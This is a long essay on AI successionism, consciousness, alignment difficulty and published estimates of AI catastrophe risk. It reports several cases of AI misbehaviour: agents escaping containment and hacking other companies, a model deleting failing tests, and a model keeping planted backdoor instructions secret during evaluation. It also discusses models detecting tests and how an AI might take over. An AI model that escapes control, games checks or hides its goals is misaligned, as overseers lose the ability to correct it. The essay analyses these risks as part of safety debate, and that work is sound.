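The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1987 that machines would grow into something "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*). In *Mind Children* (1988), he imagined a robot surgeon that copies a patient's brain into a computer, layer by layer, while the patient is awake. But he also counted machines that had never been human as our children. He argued that people already pass on much of what matters to them through culture, and that machines could inherit culture without any genes.

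People who compare AI successors to children make succession sound natural by assuming that it will be gentle. Parents do often hope that their children will outdo them, but they expect to die of old age, not because their children need their resources.

Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly used the same idea to criticise Elon Musk on moral grounds. Musk says he told Page at his own birthday party that humans must still exist in the future, and that Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring them. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them argue, wrote in 2017 that Page saw digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Both Musk and Tegmark disagreed with Page.

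Animal rights philosophers use "speciesism" to mean giving a creature's interests less weight only because of its species. The charge is reasonable against someone who would ignore a machine's suffering because the machine is made of silicon, but it has much less force against someone who doesn't want to be killed, since people can want to go on living without thinking they matter more than anyone else.

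Richard Sutton's case is more of a forecast. He gave Dwarkesh Patel four premises in 2025: humanity has no single government able to decide its course, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that succession to AIs, or to people enhanced by AI, is inevitable. He thinks we can still choose how to feel about it, and he would like us to be proud of our successors as our offspring. It would be easier to be proud of them if they turned out well, but his premises don't establish that they will.

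Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, is more selective about successors. He wants a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that we would prefer it to humanity as the ruler of the future. He says it must be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. He told the symposium that humanity is the torch that now carries the flame of consciousness, and that something else might carry it further. The programme for his January 2026 conversation with the journalist Robert Wright, published by NonZero Newsletter (2026), includes a segment on "succession scenarios to avoid".

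The e/acc founders set a lower bar for successors. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they disclaim any allegiance to biology and argue that people will one day see attachment to the human form much as we now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. But astronomers gave up that belief because observations contradicted it, whereas no observation could show that people are wrong to care about their own kind.

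### Would there be anyone there?

Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. Functionalists think a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, so the right program would be conscious on any computer. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical pattern of causes inside a system. If it is correct, an ordinary computer that perfectly simulated a human brain would experience almost nothing. Asking the machines won't help much, because a language model trained on human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any.

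In their notes, the e/acc founders tell readers not to worry about "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, meaning ones with no inner experience. They expect conscious minds to outcompete these through evolution.

Natural selection can favour a trait for its own sake only if the trait changes what a creature does or how much the creature costs to run. Hearts evolved because they pump blood. They also make a thumping noise, but nothing ever selected hearts for the noise, and a silent pump would have done just as well. The e/acc argument works if consciousness is like the pumping, and fails if it is like the thumping. There are three possibilities:

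- Consciousness does a job that nothing else can do as cheaply. Zombies would then tend to lose.
- Consciousness comes automatically with high intelligence. There would then be no highly intelligent zombies to worry about, and competition would have nothing to do with it.
- Consciousness is just how brains happen to achieve intelligence, and other designs can manage without it. Zombies could then do equally well, or better if experience costs energy.

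The notes posit that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain threshold. If so, zombies would lose simply because they were less intelligent. But the founders assume this threshold, and their reassurance about zombies depends on that assumption.

Blindsight offers a little support for the idea that consciousness is useful. People with this condition, which follows damage to part of the brain's visual system, say they see nothing in part of their field of view. Yet when made to guess, they can locate objects there far more often than chance. They rarely use this information unprompted, so awareness may help people act freely on what the brain has detected. This evidence comes from human brains and may not apply to AI. Stockfish, for example, plays better chess than any person, though hardly anyone thinks it is conscious.

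Nick Bostrom has argued that competition could instead eliminate consciousness. In *Superintelligence* he imagines an economy of digital minds that can swap parts of themselves for faster, specialised modules. A mind that rents a module for arithmetic loses nothing it would miss. But if it and its rivals keep making such trades, eventually only efficient modules exchanging data may remain, with no mind that experiences anything. He calls the result "a Disneyland without children", full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them.

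Bostrom and the e/acc founders both reason from competition, but they reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether consciousness is useful enough to survive it. Nobody knows who is right. If Bostrom is wrong, people will have worried unnecessarily. An error by the e/acc founders would be worse, because a civilisation without consciousness could spread across the galaxy while its machines wrote movingly about inner lives they did not have.

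### Would they care about anything good?

For a future of AI successors to be worth having, the successors would need to live good lives or do good things, as well as being conscious. Animals in cramped cages are conscious, but few people think the world is better for having more of them.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shaped it had inherited human values in detail. He suggested that minds with every human value except our dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. He also suggested that minds with all our values except our concern for experience itself would make brilliant discoveries that nobody would enjoy, though he admitted he didn't know whether such minds were possible.

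How much value an AI successor would carry depends partly on how the ingredients of a good future combine. Suppose there are ten, such as freedom, variety and friendship, and each gets a score from 0 to 1. If the value of the future is the average of the scores, a successor that scores 0 on one ingredient and 1 on the rest still achieves 90% of the possible value. If the value is the ten scores multiplied together, the same successor achieves none, and one that scores 0.8 on every ingredient achieves only about 11%. Yudkowsky thinks the scores of at least some ingredients should be multiplied. He also expects a powerful optimiser to drive anything its goals leave out close to zero.

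The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that if small differences in values ruin a future once a powerful mind acts on them, we should fear other people's values too, since even neighbours don't weigh freedom against pleasure in exactly the same way. Either human values are close enough for a neighbour's future to be good, in which case value is less fragile than it sounded, or almost nobody can be trusted with the future except oneself. Yudkowsky can reply that all humans share a brain design, and with it boredom, affection and humour, so they differ far less from one another than from an arbitrary AI. That is a good reply for an arbitrary AI, but a weaker one for an AI that has learned from billions of pages of human writing.

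In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, built on this point to make a broader challenge to utilitarians, who want the future to contain as much well-being as possible and often assume that an unaligned AI would produce hardly any. He observed that humans don't aim to maximise total well-being either, since they spend most of their money on themselves and their families. AIs that learn from human data and have to cooperate and trade in a complicated society may well be conscious and have rich preferences. So he sees no strong reason to expect their civilisation to contain less value than ours.

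The usual answer is that a small altruistic minority can matter a great deal. Suppose people devote 1% of their resources to deliberately creating good lives, and that this does 1,000 times as much good per unit as ordinary spending. The total is then 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 11, compared with 1 for a civilisation that has no altruists, though nobody knows what the real factor would be. Barnett can respond that some of the AIs might also be altruists, having learned from the same books. He has shown that "unaligned" doesn't mean "worthless" and that anyone who uses the words interchangeably needs to justify doing so, but not that the two futures would be equally good.

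### Who deserves the keys?

In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Paul Christiano distinguished between AIs that deserve moral consideration, meaning it would be wrong to hurt them, and AIs that are good successors, meaning we would be glad to let them run the world their own way. A toddler deserves moral consideration but would not be a good successor. Christiano worried that people would confuse the two, because an AI that seems to suffer will arouse sympathy, and sympathetic people may want to set it free.

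He didn't rule out that unaligned successors could be good. He considered a computer simulation in which a civilisation evolves from scratch. Its members would have their own history of families, bargains and wars, and might have learned something like decency from it. We could then test whether they would treat a civilisation in their power as they would hope to be treated, and release only those who would. The idea appeals partly because it seems fair, since we might be undergoing the same kind of test ourselves. Nobody could run this experiment today, and a clever enough civilisation might notice the test and behave well just to pass it. Still, it is one of the few proposals that specify what a worthy successor would have to demonstrate.

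Carlsmith thinks the debate pays too much attention to what the AI wants and too little to how it behaves towards others. In his 2024 essay series, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he asks people to treat AIs with some gentleness, as possible fellow beings whom we could wrong. To show that loving a strange creature doesn't make it safe, he also tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who lived among Alaskan grizzly bears, loved them, and was killed and eaten by one in 2003.

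Carlsmith draws on the ordinary liberal idea that people with very different aims can live together if they respect one another's boundaries. Someone who cared only about stamps would be no threat to his neighbours as long as he left their houses alone. An AI that took over by force would have done something terrible even if the things it valued were good. The same principle applies to how humans treat AIs, because creating a mind with its own interests and keeping it in permanent servitude might also be a serious wrong.

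### Descent, consent and killing

An AI researcher at the New York symposium told Vox that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human text and in some sense the human spirit would live on. By that standard a library would also be an heir, since it too preserves human text. AIs could descend from humans by being copies of human brains, by inheriting human values, or merely by existing because humans built them. Moravec's word "children" covers all three, but only the first two preserve much that a dying humanity would recognise.

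Some form of consent seems a more natural requirement, but polling suggests successionists would struggle to get it. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, which found that Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia were unpopular. Those visions mostly include living, prosperous humans, so a future without humans would presumably be even less popular.

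Unanimous consent is too much to ask of any large change, and no generation has agreed to everything the next one did with the world. But earlier generations weren't deciding whether to let someone kill everybody. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient for organs that would save five others. If that is right, then however good the successors are, their value can't justify killing the people they replace. This objection doesn't depend on whether the AIs would be conscious or what they would value. A strict utilitarian can reject it, but would then also have to accept that the surgeon may kill the patient.

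The objection doesn't cover every way AIs could replace humanity. Suppose women everywhere had an average of 1.2 children, roughly the rate in several rich countries today. Keeping the population steady takes about 2.1, so each generation would be 57% as large as the last, and the world's population would fall from 8.3 billion to about a million in 16 generations, or some 500 years. If AIs gradually took over the work, humanity could disappear without anyone dying early. Many people would still call that a great loss, but since nobody would have been murdered, they would have to explain the loss in terms of what humans contribute or how much we care about our own continuation.

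Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox report, asks to whom the successors would be more valuable. She answers that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This is a good reply to people who claim to rank species from the viewpoint of the cosmos, and it shows that people don't need to prove their cosmic superiority before defending their own lives. It doesn't show that AIs would have no value, because they might be valuable to themselves.

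### The charge of pro-extinctionism

Many risk advocates also hope for digital minds. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both come from the transhumanist movement, whose members want people to be able to outgrow their bodies. Scott Alexander wrote in October 2026 that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would consign us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) cites another of Alexander's essays, which proposes that if a superintelligence were truly godlike in wisdom and benevolence, we should ask it to arrange the universe as it sees fit. These advocates object to successors that companies have developed in a hurry, whose goals nobody can check, and which might take over the world without human consent.

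Émile Torres thinks that talk of "successionists" spares other people criticism they deserve. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes two steps: creating or becoming a posthuman species, and replacing humanity with it. In Torres's terms, people who accept only the first hold the coexistence view, and those who accept both hold the replacement view, or "pro-extinctionism." Torres applies the latter label to many who hope to upload their own minds, as well as to people who want AIs to displace us. Torres includes Yudkowsky, who campaigns to stop companies from building superintelligence.

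The wider charge is partly fair. Transforming the species is a large ambition to pursue on everyone's behalf, and some of its supporters are ambivalent about the rest of humanity. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts that when a New York Times columnist asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated at length before saying yes. He then said he wanted people to be able to change their whole bodies.

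Wanting to change oneself differs from wanting others gone. If some people upload their minds and others stay as they are, humanity has not died out. If everyone freely chose to upload, *Homo sapiens* would end, but nobody would have lost their life against their will. Using the same word for this and a massacre hides the difference most people care about.

Torres answers that coexistence would never last, because posthumans would find us useless and would want the resources we use. Those resources would be modest, since the Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's energy, as Musk remarks in *Elon Musk*, an interview with Patel. Yudkowsky has argued that needing so little wouldn't save us from an AI that didn't care about us. In a 2024 essay he compared asking it to spare the Earth's sunlight to asking a man who has $170 billion for $77. The sum is trivial to the man, but he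 still won't give it to a stranger for nothing.

Torres and Yudkowsky reason alike about indifferent minds, but they disagree about whether posthumans could care about ordinary people and keep caring. Yudkowsky thinks someone could in principle build a superintelligence that did. Torres gives no strong reason why that is impossible. Still, anyone who favours coexistence needs to explain what would sustain it for thousands of years, and few have tried.

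*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a less flattering explanation of why successionism might spread, whether or not it is true. People who build something they think could end humanity are under some strain, and a philosophy that treats that ending as noble relieves it. This gives builders a reason to distrust the idea when it comforts them, though it isn't evidence that the idea is false.

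### Musk's biological bootloader

A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and is then no longer needed. On August 3, 2014, Musk wrote that he hoped we were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls. He added that this unfortunately looked increasingly likely, according to the Spanish translation in Alvy's *Superinteligencias futuras* (2015).

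In his post of October 5, 2026, Musk used the same image without the regret, and counted spreading superintelligence to the stars as a great success. Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace us. In reactions that Torres reproduces, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought that Musk's endgame was finally clear. Five days after the post, Dean Ball of OpenAI, a rival of Musk's AI company, wrote that Musk had claimed we were building a successor species, and challenged Marc Andreessen and others to say whether they agreed. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presented the post more mildly, as a new version of an old warning from someone who still talks about AI's risks.

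Read literally, the post is about what would count as success for a bootloader. It doesn't say that humans are only bootloaders or that they should die out afterwards, and superintelligence could reach the stars while people kept living on Earth. Musk's other remarks are a better guide to his view, though they are mixed. Earlier in the year he had told Patel that it would be good for intelligence to spread into the future, "ideally" including human intelligence. When Patel asked whether SpaceX's mission would then succeed with only AIs on Mars, Musk said he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to be "along for the ride". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concluded that Musk didn't seem especially concerned about whether humans survive.

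In the same interview, Musk argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe would have reason to keep us. It would find humanity more interesting than bare rock, and wiping us out would gain it very few extra robots. Patel objected that the AI could turn the same matter into something more interesting than humans. Musk answered that a million copies of one robot would be dull, but Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different robots. Even an AI that found humans interesting might be satisfied with a small sample of people, or with experiments on them.

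Musk has consistently said that people won't stay in charge. He repeated this to his biographer Walter Isaacson on October 20 and compared our likely position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, according to the Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026).

On December 1, Musk came closest to clarifying the post, in the first episode of the podcast *God Coded* (Purificacion, 2026, *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image*). The interviewer asked whether it would be a tragedy or a law of nature if humans were only a bootloader. Musk replied that digital intelligence would outweigh biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but that humans shouldn't leave the stage because of it. In the translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he prefers the future of Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent machines look after people and help them flourish.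 He also retold the story of Page and the "speciesist" remark, again placing himself on the human side.

Musk argued that civilisation should keep humans as a safety net because they have proved that they can survive on Earth, while nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is. 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026) reports that he also put the chance of a runaway superintelligence killing everyone, or nearly everyone, above zero. If engineers one day showed that digital minds were perfectly reliable, this practical argument for keeping humans would no longer hold, and Musk would have to rely on the loyalty to humanity for which Page reproached him.

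## How hard is alignment, and how likely is catastrophe?

Two people can agree that superintelligence is almost certainly coming and still disagree fiftyfold about the chance of disaster. Splitting p(doom) into three probabilities shows how:

p(doom) = P(superintelligence) × P(misaligned, given superintelligence) × P(catastrophe, given both)

Suppose a pessimist and an optimist both give superintelligence a 90% chance. The pessimist thinks it would be misaligned with 70% probability, and that a misaligned one would cause a catastrophe with 80% probability. The pessimist's p(doom) is therefore 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%. The optimist puts the last two probabilities at 5% and 20%, for a p(doom) of 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.9%. The pessimist's figure is 56 times as high. Their differing views on alignment account for a factor of 14, and their differing views on whether anyone could stop a misaligned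 AI account for a factor of four.

The first probability can also differ over a short period. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If they agreed about everything else, Kokotajlo's p(doom) for that period would still be over 2.5 times Erdil's.

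The formula also leaves out some ways things could go wrong. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, says he would be pessimistic even if controlling AI were technically easy, because of competition and coordination failures. Someone who knows how to build a safe system may still build a cheaper one. People could also use an obedient AI to do great harm.

Misalignment is also a matter of degree. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that current AIs try to do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of requests. He is 80% confident that, if so, the same will be true of early superintelligences, which implies about a 72% chance that both hold. Even then, he thinks the existential risk from misalignment would exceed 10% because of the rare exceptions. At a billion requests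 a day, one failure in a million would mean 1,000 failures a day. Most would be trivial, but a single failure by a very capable AI might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who took part in the discussion, thinks most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large unintended goals, though rare lapses could make that outcome more likely. Kokotajlo asked whether the claim about current AIs would also be true of human slaves. Enslaved people mostly did as they were told, but their owners could infer very little from this obedience about what they would do if freed.

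### Why training might produce the wrong goals

MIRI divides alignment into two problems, choosing a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue (outer alignment) and getting a chosen goal into the system (inner alignment). MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more basic problem, because developers who can't instil any particular goal don't yet need to worry about having chosen a bad one.

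An AI's grades in training depend only on its behaviour, so an AI that wants to help people, one that wants high scores, and one that wants something else but expects trouble if it reveals this could all give the same answer and get the same grade. MIRI compares this to training a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns to connect some actions with the whip, but it doesn't learn to share your wish to stay alive.

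A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, also needs people who can tell good answers from bad ones. They can judge a poem or a short program, but perhaps not a plan for a new kind of power station whose consequences will unfold over decades. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that its current techniques would not scale to superintelligence. It set up a team to find better ones, then disbanded it ten months later after a series of resignations.

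Testing before release doesn't settle the matter either. MIRI argues that giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, wouldn't show you whether they would abuse real power. Similarly, an AI that would take over if it could may behave well while it can't, which makes it hard to distinguish from one that never would. Developers would then get their first fully realistic test only when the AI was strong enough to take over, and they might not survive a bad result.

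### Is there only one try?

Readers of the essay on LessWrong argued at length about this "first critical try". One defender of the idea, commenting on MIRI's post, compared it to raising a dragon in a city. The commenter argued that however much you learn from the harmless baby, and whether it grows up in a day or a decade, you have to apply those lessons correctly the first time to an adult that could burn the city down.

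A critic replied that a change of conditions isn't dangerous in itself, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic said MIRI needs to specify which differences between a weak AI and a strong one would make safety methods fail. The defender then supposed that 24 things change, and that careful developers see early signs of 12 and think of another 6 in advance, which leaves 6 surprises. If each surprise has an independent 90% chance of being harmless, the chance that all 6 are harmless is 53%. If each has a 99% chance, it is 94%. The dragon story gives no evidence about which figure is closer to the truth.

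The critic was more worried about differences that arise when an AI is deliberately working against its developers. Whether they notice a problem is then closely tied to whether the AI could get away with a takeover, so passing tests would be poor evidence of safety. Paul Christiano, whom another commenter quotes, takes a position between the two. He agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he doesn't accept that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures.

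### Why alignment might be easy

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope wrote the best-known case for optimism, *AI is easy to control*, in 2023. According to Byrnes, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They point out that developers can read and change every number in a neural network and run as many controlled experiments on it as they like, which is more access than any parent or employer has had to another mind.

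They also argue that training would tend to remove a hidden plot. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* quotes their claim that if an AI is secretly planning to kill you, "gradient descent will notice this" and make such planning less likely. Gradient descent is the algorithm that adjusts the network during training. A person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, but a plot uses part of the network, which training could repurpose for something that improves the score.

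This is a reasonable argument against plots that make an AI worse at its tasks. It is weaker against an AI that has concluded it should do every task well for now, because that AI would score very well. MIRI adds that there are no separate "badness" circuits to remove, because the skills an AI would need for a takeover, such as long-term planning and understanding people, are the same ones that make it useful. Developers can also read the numbers inside a model without understanding what they do. Neel Nanda, who leads research on this at Google DeepMind, said in 2024 that it was "absolutely ridiculous" to conclude from some progress that researchers were on top of the problem.

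Another reason for optimism is that language models learn human concepts from human writing. Researchers once worried that nobody could write down everything people value in enough detail for a machine. A model trained on billions of pages already represents much of what people mean by "harm" or "fairness", so alignment training may only have to direct it towards concepts it already has. This helps a great deal with outer alignment but less with inner alignment, because a system can understand people's values without sharing them, as a con man does. *Some quick thoughts* makes a similar point by comparing AIs with children. Parents don't need to specify their values mathematically because a child is already inclined to want many of the same things, but an AI's developers can't assume this.

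Optimists also expect developers to correct their mistakes as they go. Customers stop paying for a coding agent that deletes their files, so its maker has a strong reason to fix the problem and carry the fix into the next model. This process has worked well for failures that customers notice and survive. It gives much less protection against an AI that behaves well until it no longer needs customers, which is the case MIRI fears most.

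### Verdon's safeguard

Guillaume Verdon would rather rely on variety and competition than on getting any one system right. If many people run many different AIs and one goes wrong, the others can resist it. According to *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (Adams and Hoffman, 2024), he thinks the people he calls doomers are taking humanity in the worst possible direction. *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview by the physicist Steve Hsu, also covers the connection Verdon sees between their arguments and the centralisation of power.

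More AIs would mean more chances for one of them to be misaligned. If twenty superintelligences each had the optimist's 5% chance of misalignment, and these chances were independent, the probability of at least one being misaligned would be 64%. To keep the overall risk as low as it was with one system, the chance of catastrophe if at least one system is misaligned would have to fall from 20% to less than 1.6%.

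It might fall that far if defence were much easier than attack. That is sometimes true in cybersecurity, but probably not with an engineered virus, because the defenders have to protect everyone. Twenty AIs could also all fail in the same way if companies train them by similar methods on much the same text, leaving none to resist.

### What recent evidence adds

Much of this argument used to rest on analogies with tigers, children and dragons, but there is now more direct evidence. In May 2026, AI agents at OpenAI began to break out of containment and soon reached the internet. In July, some of them hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In a post with Duncan Sabien on the first anniversary of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of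 July, and in August it emerged that events had been much worse.

Pessimists can see this as instrumental convergence, since the agents sought resources and access that nobody had meant them to have. Optimists can point out that the agents seem to have been seeking better results on their tasks, and that people shut them down. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. Optimists predicted this kind of correction, though the companies made it after the damage.

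Anthropic has become slightly less reassuring about its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company rated a similar risk "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Much of the reassurance depends on that judgment, because Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment had gone unnoticed.

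Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but asked for no redactions.

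Independent reviewers agreed that the danger of catastrophe from July's models was low, and optimists can fairly cite that. But the reviewers' main reason will stop applying as models improve, and they found much less support for a low chance of misalignment in later models.

A model may also detect that it is being tested, which makes any such review harder. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August report that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

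Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 1,000 test runs. If it never suspects a test, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. If it suspects a test in 960 of the runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. With the same confidence, we can then say only that it misbehaves less than about 7% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. The model may behave equally well in both cases, so its suspicion doesn't prove deceit.

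Training can also hide a problem instead of removing it. MIRI warns that if developers reject AIs whose thoughts look dangerous, they may only drive such thoughts "underground". It cites *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper in which Anthropic researchers gave an AI secret instructions during training. The AI kept the instructions secret during evaluations and tried, not very competently, to work out when lying would improve its chances of release. Pessimists expect more capable models to do this better. An optimist can answer that the researchers planted the instructions, so the experiment shows that such deceit is possible but not that ordinary training produces it.

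Ordinary training does produce some cheating. In the discussion of MIRI's post, one commenter complained that Anthropic's model Sonnet was deleting tests that its code failed instead of rewriting the code, and asked how many such failures it would take before people expected more. Another replied that if developers found remedies that worked well, then slowly made models more capable until they could replace AI researchers, the remedies would probably keep working through one more tenfold increase in effective compute. That argument depends on slow progress, but progress has since sped up.

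Nobody yet has a good way to tell whether alignment training has succeeded. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed in their November debate about how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to seize control, and that companies may have only taught their models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

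In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano says he expects better graders and fixes for cheating to help with the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The combined odds could be better, since three approaches that each had a 40% chance of working and failed independently would give a 78% chance that at least one worked. Their failures probably wouldn't be independent, though, because most of the approaches require people to judge whether an AI is being honest. Christiano hopes that AIs will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

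### The odds people give

Few people publish all three probabilities. They usually give one number, and the events and periods these numbers cover vary so much that they are hard to rank. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes recent statements by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, gave his figure in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives the period for Christiano's higher estimate and links to a report of an estimate by the researcher Alex Turner.

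| Who | Date | Event | Time span | Stated odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | September 2025 | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods | None | No figure; stated as a certainty |
| MIRI's research leaders | August 2025 | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response | None | "upward of 90%" |
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI | None | "about a 50% chance" |
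| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover, if developers go as fast as they can | Three years | "something like a coin flip" |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | April 2024 | "the existential threat" | None | "more than 50%" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | By 2025 | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | "a 10% chance" |
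| Alex Turner | By November 2026 | AI kills humanity | Ten years | One in three, as reported |
| Buck Shlegeris | November 2026 | Death, enslavement or severe disruption of normal life | One year | "maybe 20%" |
| Evan Hubinger | 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | ">10%" |
| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI | August 2023 | Extinction-level catastrophe | None | Between 10% and 90% |
| Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope | 2023 | Human extinction from AI | None | About 1% |
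| Guillaume Verdon | By 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AGI | None | "zero or near zero", as reported by Torres |
| Marc Andreessen | June 2023 | AI decides to kill humanity | None | No figure |

Hinton, Hubinger and Christiano all mention 10%, but for different periods and outcomes. Spread evenly, Hinton's 10% over 20 years is about 0.5% a year, and 10% over Hubinger's ten years is about 1% a year. Christiano's figure is for a single year, and if that risk continued for a decade, the total would be 65%. Hinton and Hubinger are talking about everyone dying, whereas Christiano is talking about an AI takeover, which could leave people alive.

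Christiano told Patel that if development doesn't slow, there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and the risk of takeover is significantly more than 10%. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, he must think that a superintelligence built at that pace would have more than roughly a 30% chance of taking over. The corresponding number is 56% for the pessimist at the start of this section and 1% for the optimist.

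When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September, he wrote only of "a meaningful risk" of losing control very soon (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano's November figures are his own, not the board's. She reports that he was influenced by hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems and by METR's finding about the pace of research at Anthropic.

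Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that a speaker at a lecture in Toronto told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. For AI to be more likely than cancer to kill a typical listener, that person's chance of dying because of AI would have to be above about 20%.

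Such figures are easy to misreport. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, attributes Shlegeris's 20% to Christiano and applies the coin flip to roughly the next year, although Christiano was talking about three years.

The table has little from accelerationists. If Verdon thinks superintelligence is very likely, he can put the risk of catastrophe at "near zero" only if he is almost sure that it will be aligned or that its rivals will contain it. His arguments give some reason to expect containment, but not enough to be almost sure of it. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is "a profound category error", because AI is not alive. MIRI replies that the chess engine Stockfish isn't alive either, but still makes whatever moves it needs to win.

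The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to rely on a similar argument, that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he now thinks people who have studied the subject answered his old objections long ago. He observes that a 30% chance of extinction within five years isn't an extreme estimate in some circles. He is too uncertain to argue for a particular position, but he has joined the advisory panel of a new institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety.

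## Why do shared premises lead to opposite conclusions about speed?

Two people can both put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and still disagree about whether to slow down, because the decision also depends on how much a delay would lower the risk and what people would lose by waiting. The shared premises about superintelligence don't include an estimate of either.

In *Winning the power to lose* (2025), Katja Grace argues that the dispute is mostly about facts. She compares accelerationists to a dog that escapes from its owner onto a road. The dog gets its way, but if it likes being alive, it is better off only if the road is safe enough. Almost everyone would benefit from a great future and nobody would benefit from being dead, so accelerationists who get their way benefit only if they are right about the risk. Several readers replied that values matter too. Adam Kaufman pointed out that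 some people would happily accept a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of an aligned superintelligence, while others would refuse even a 10% chance of extinction.

### Whose lives count

In 2003 Nick Bostrom concluded that, if we count everyone who might ever live, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This is because galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million years.

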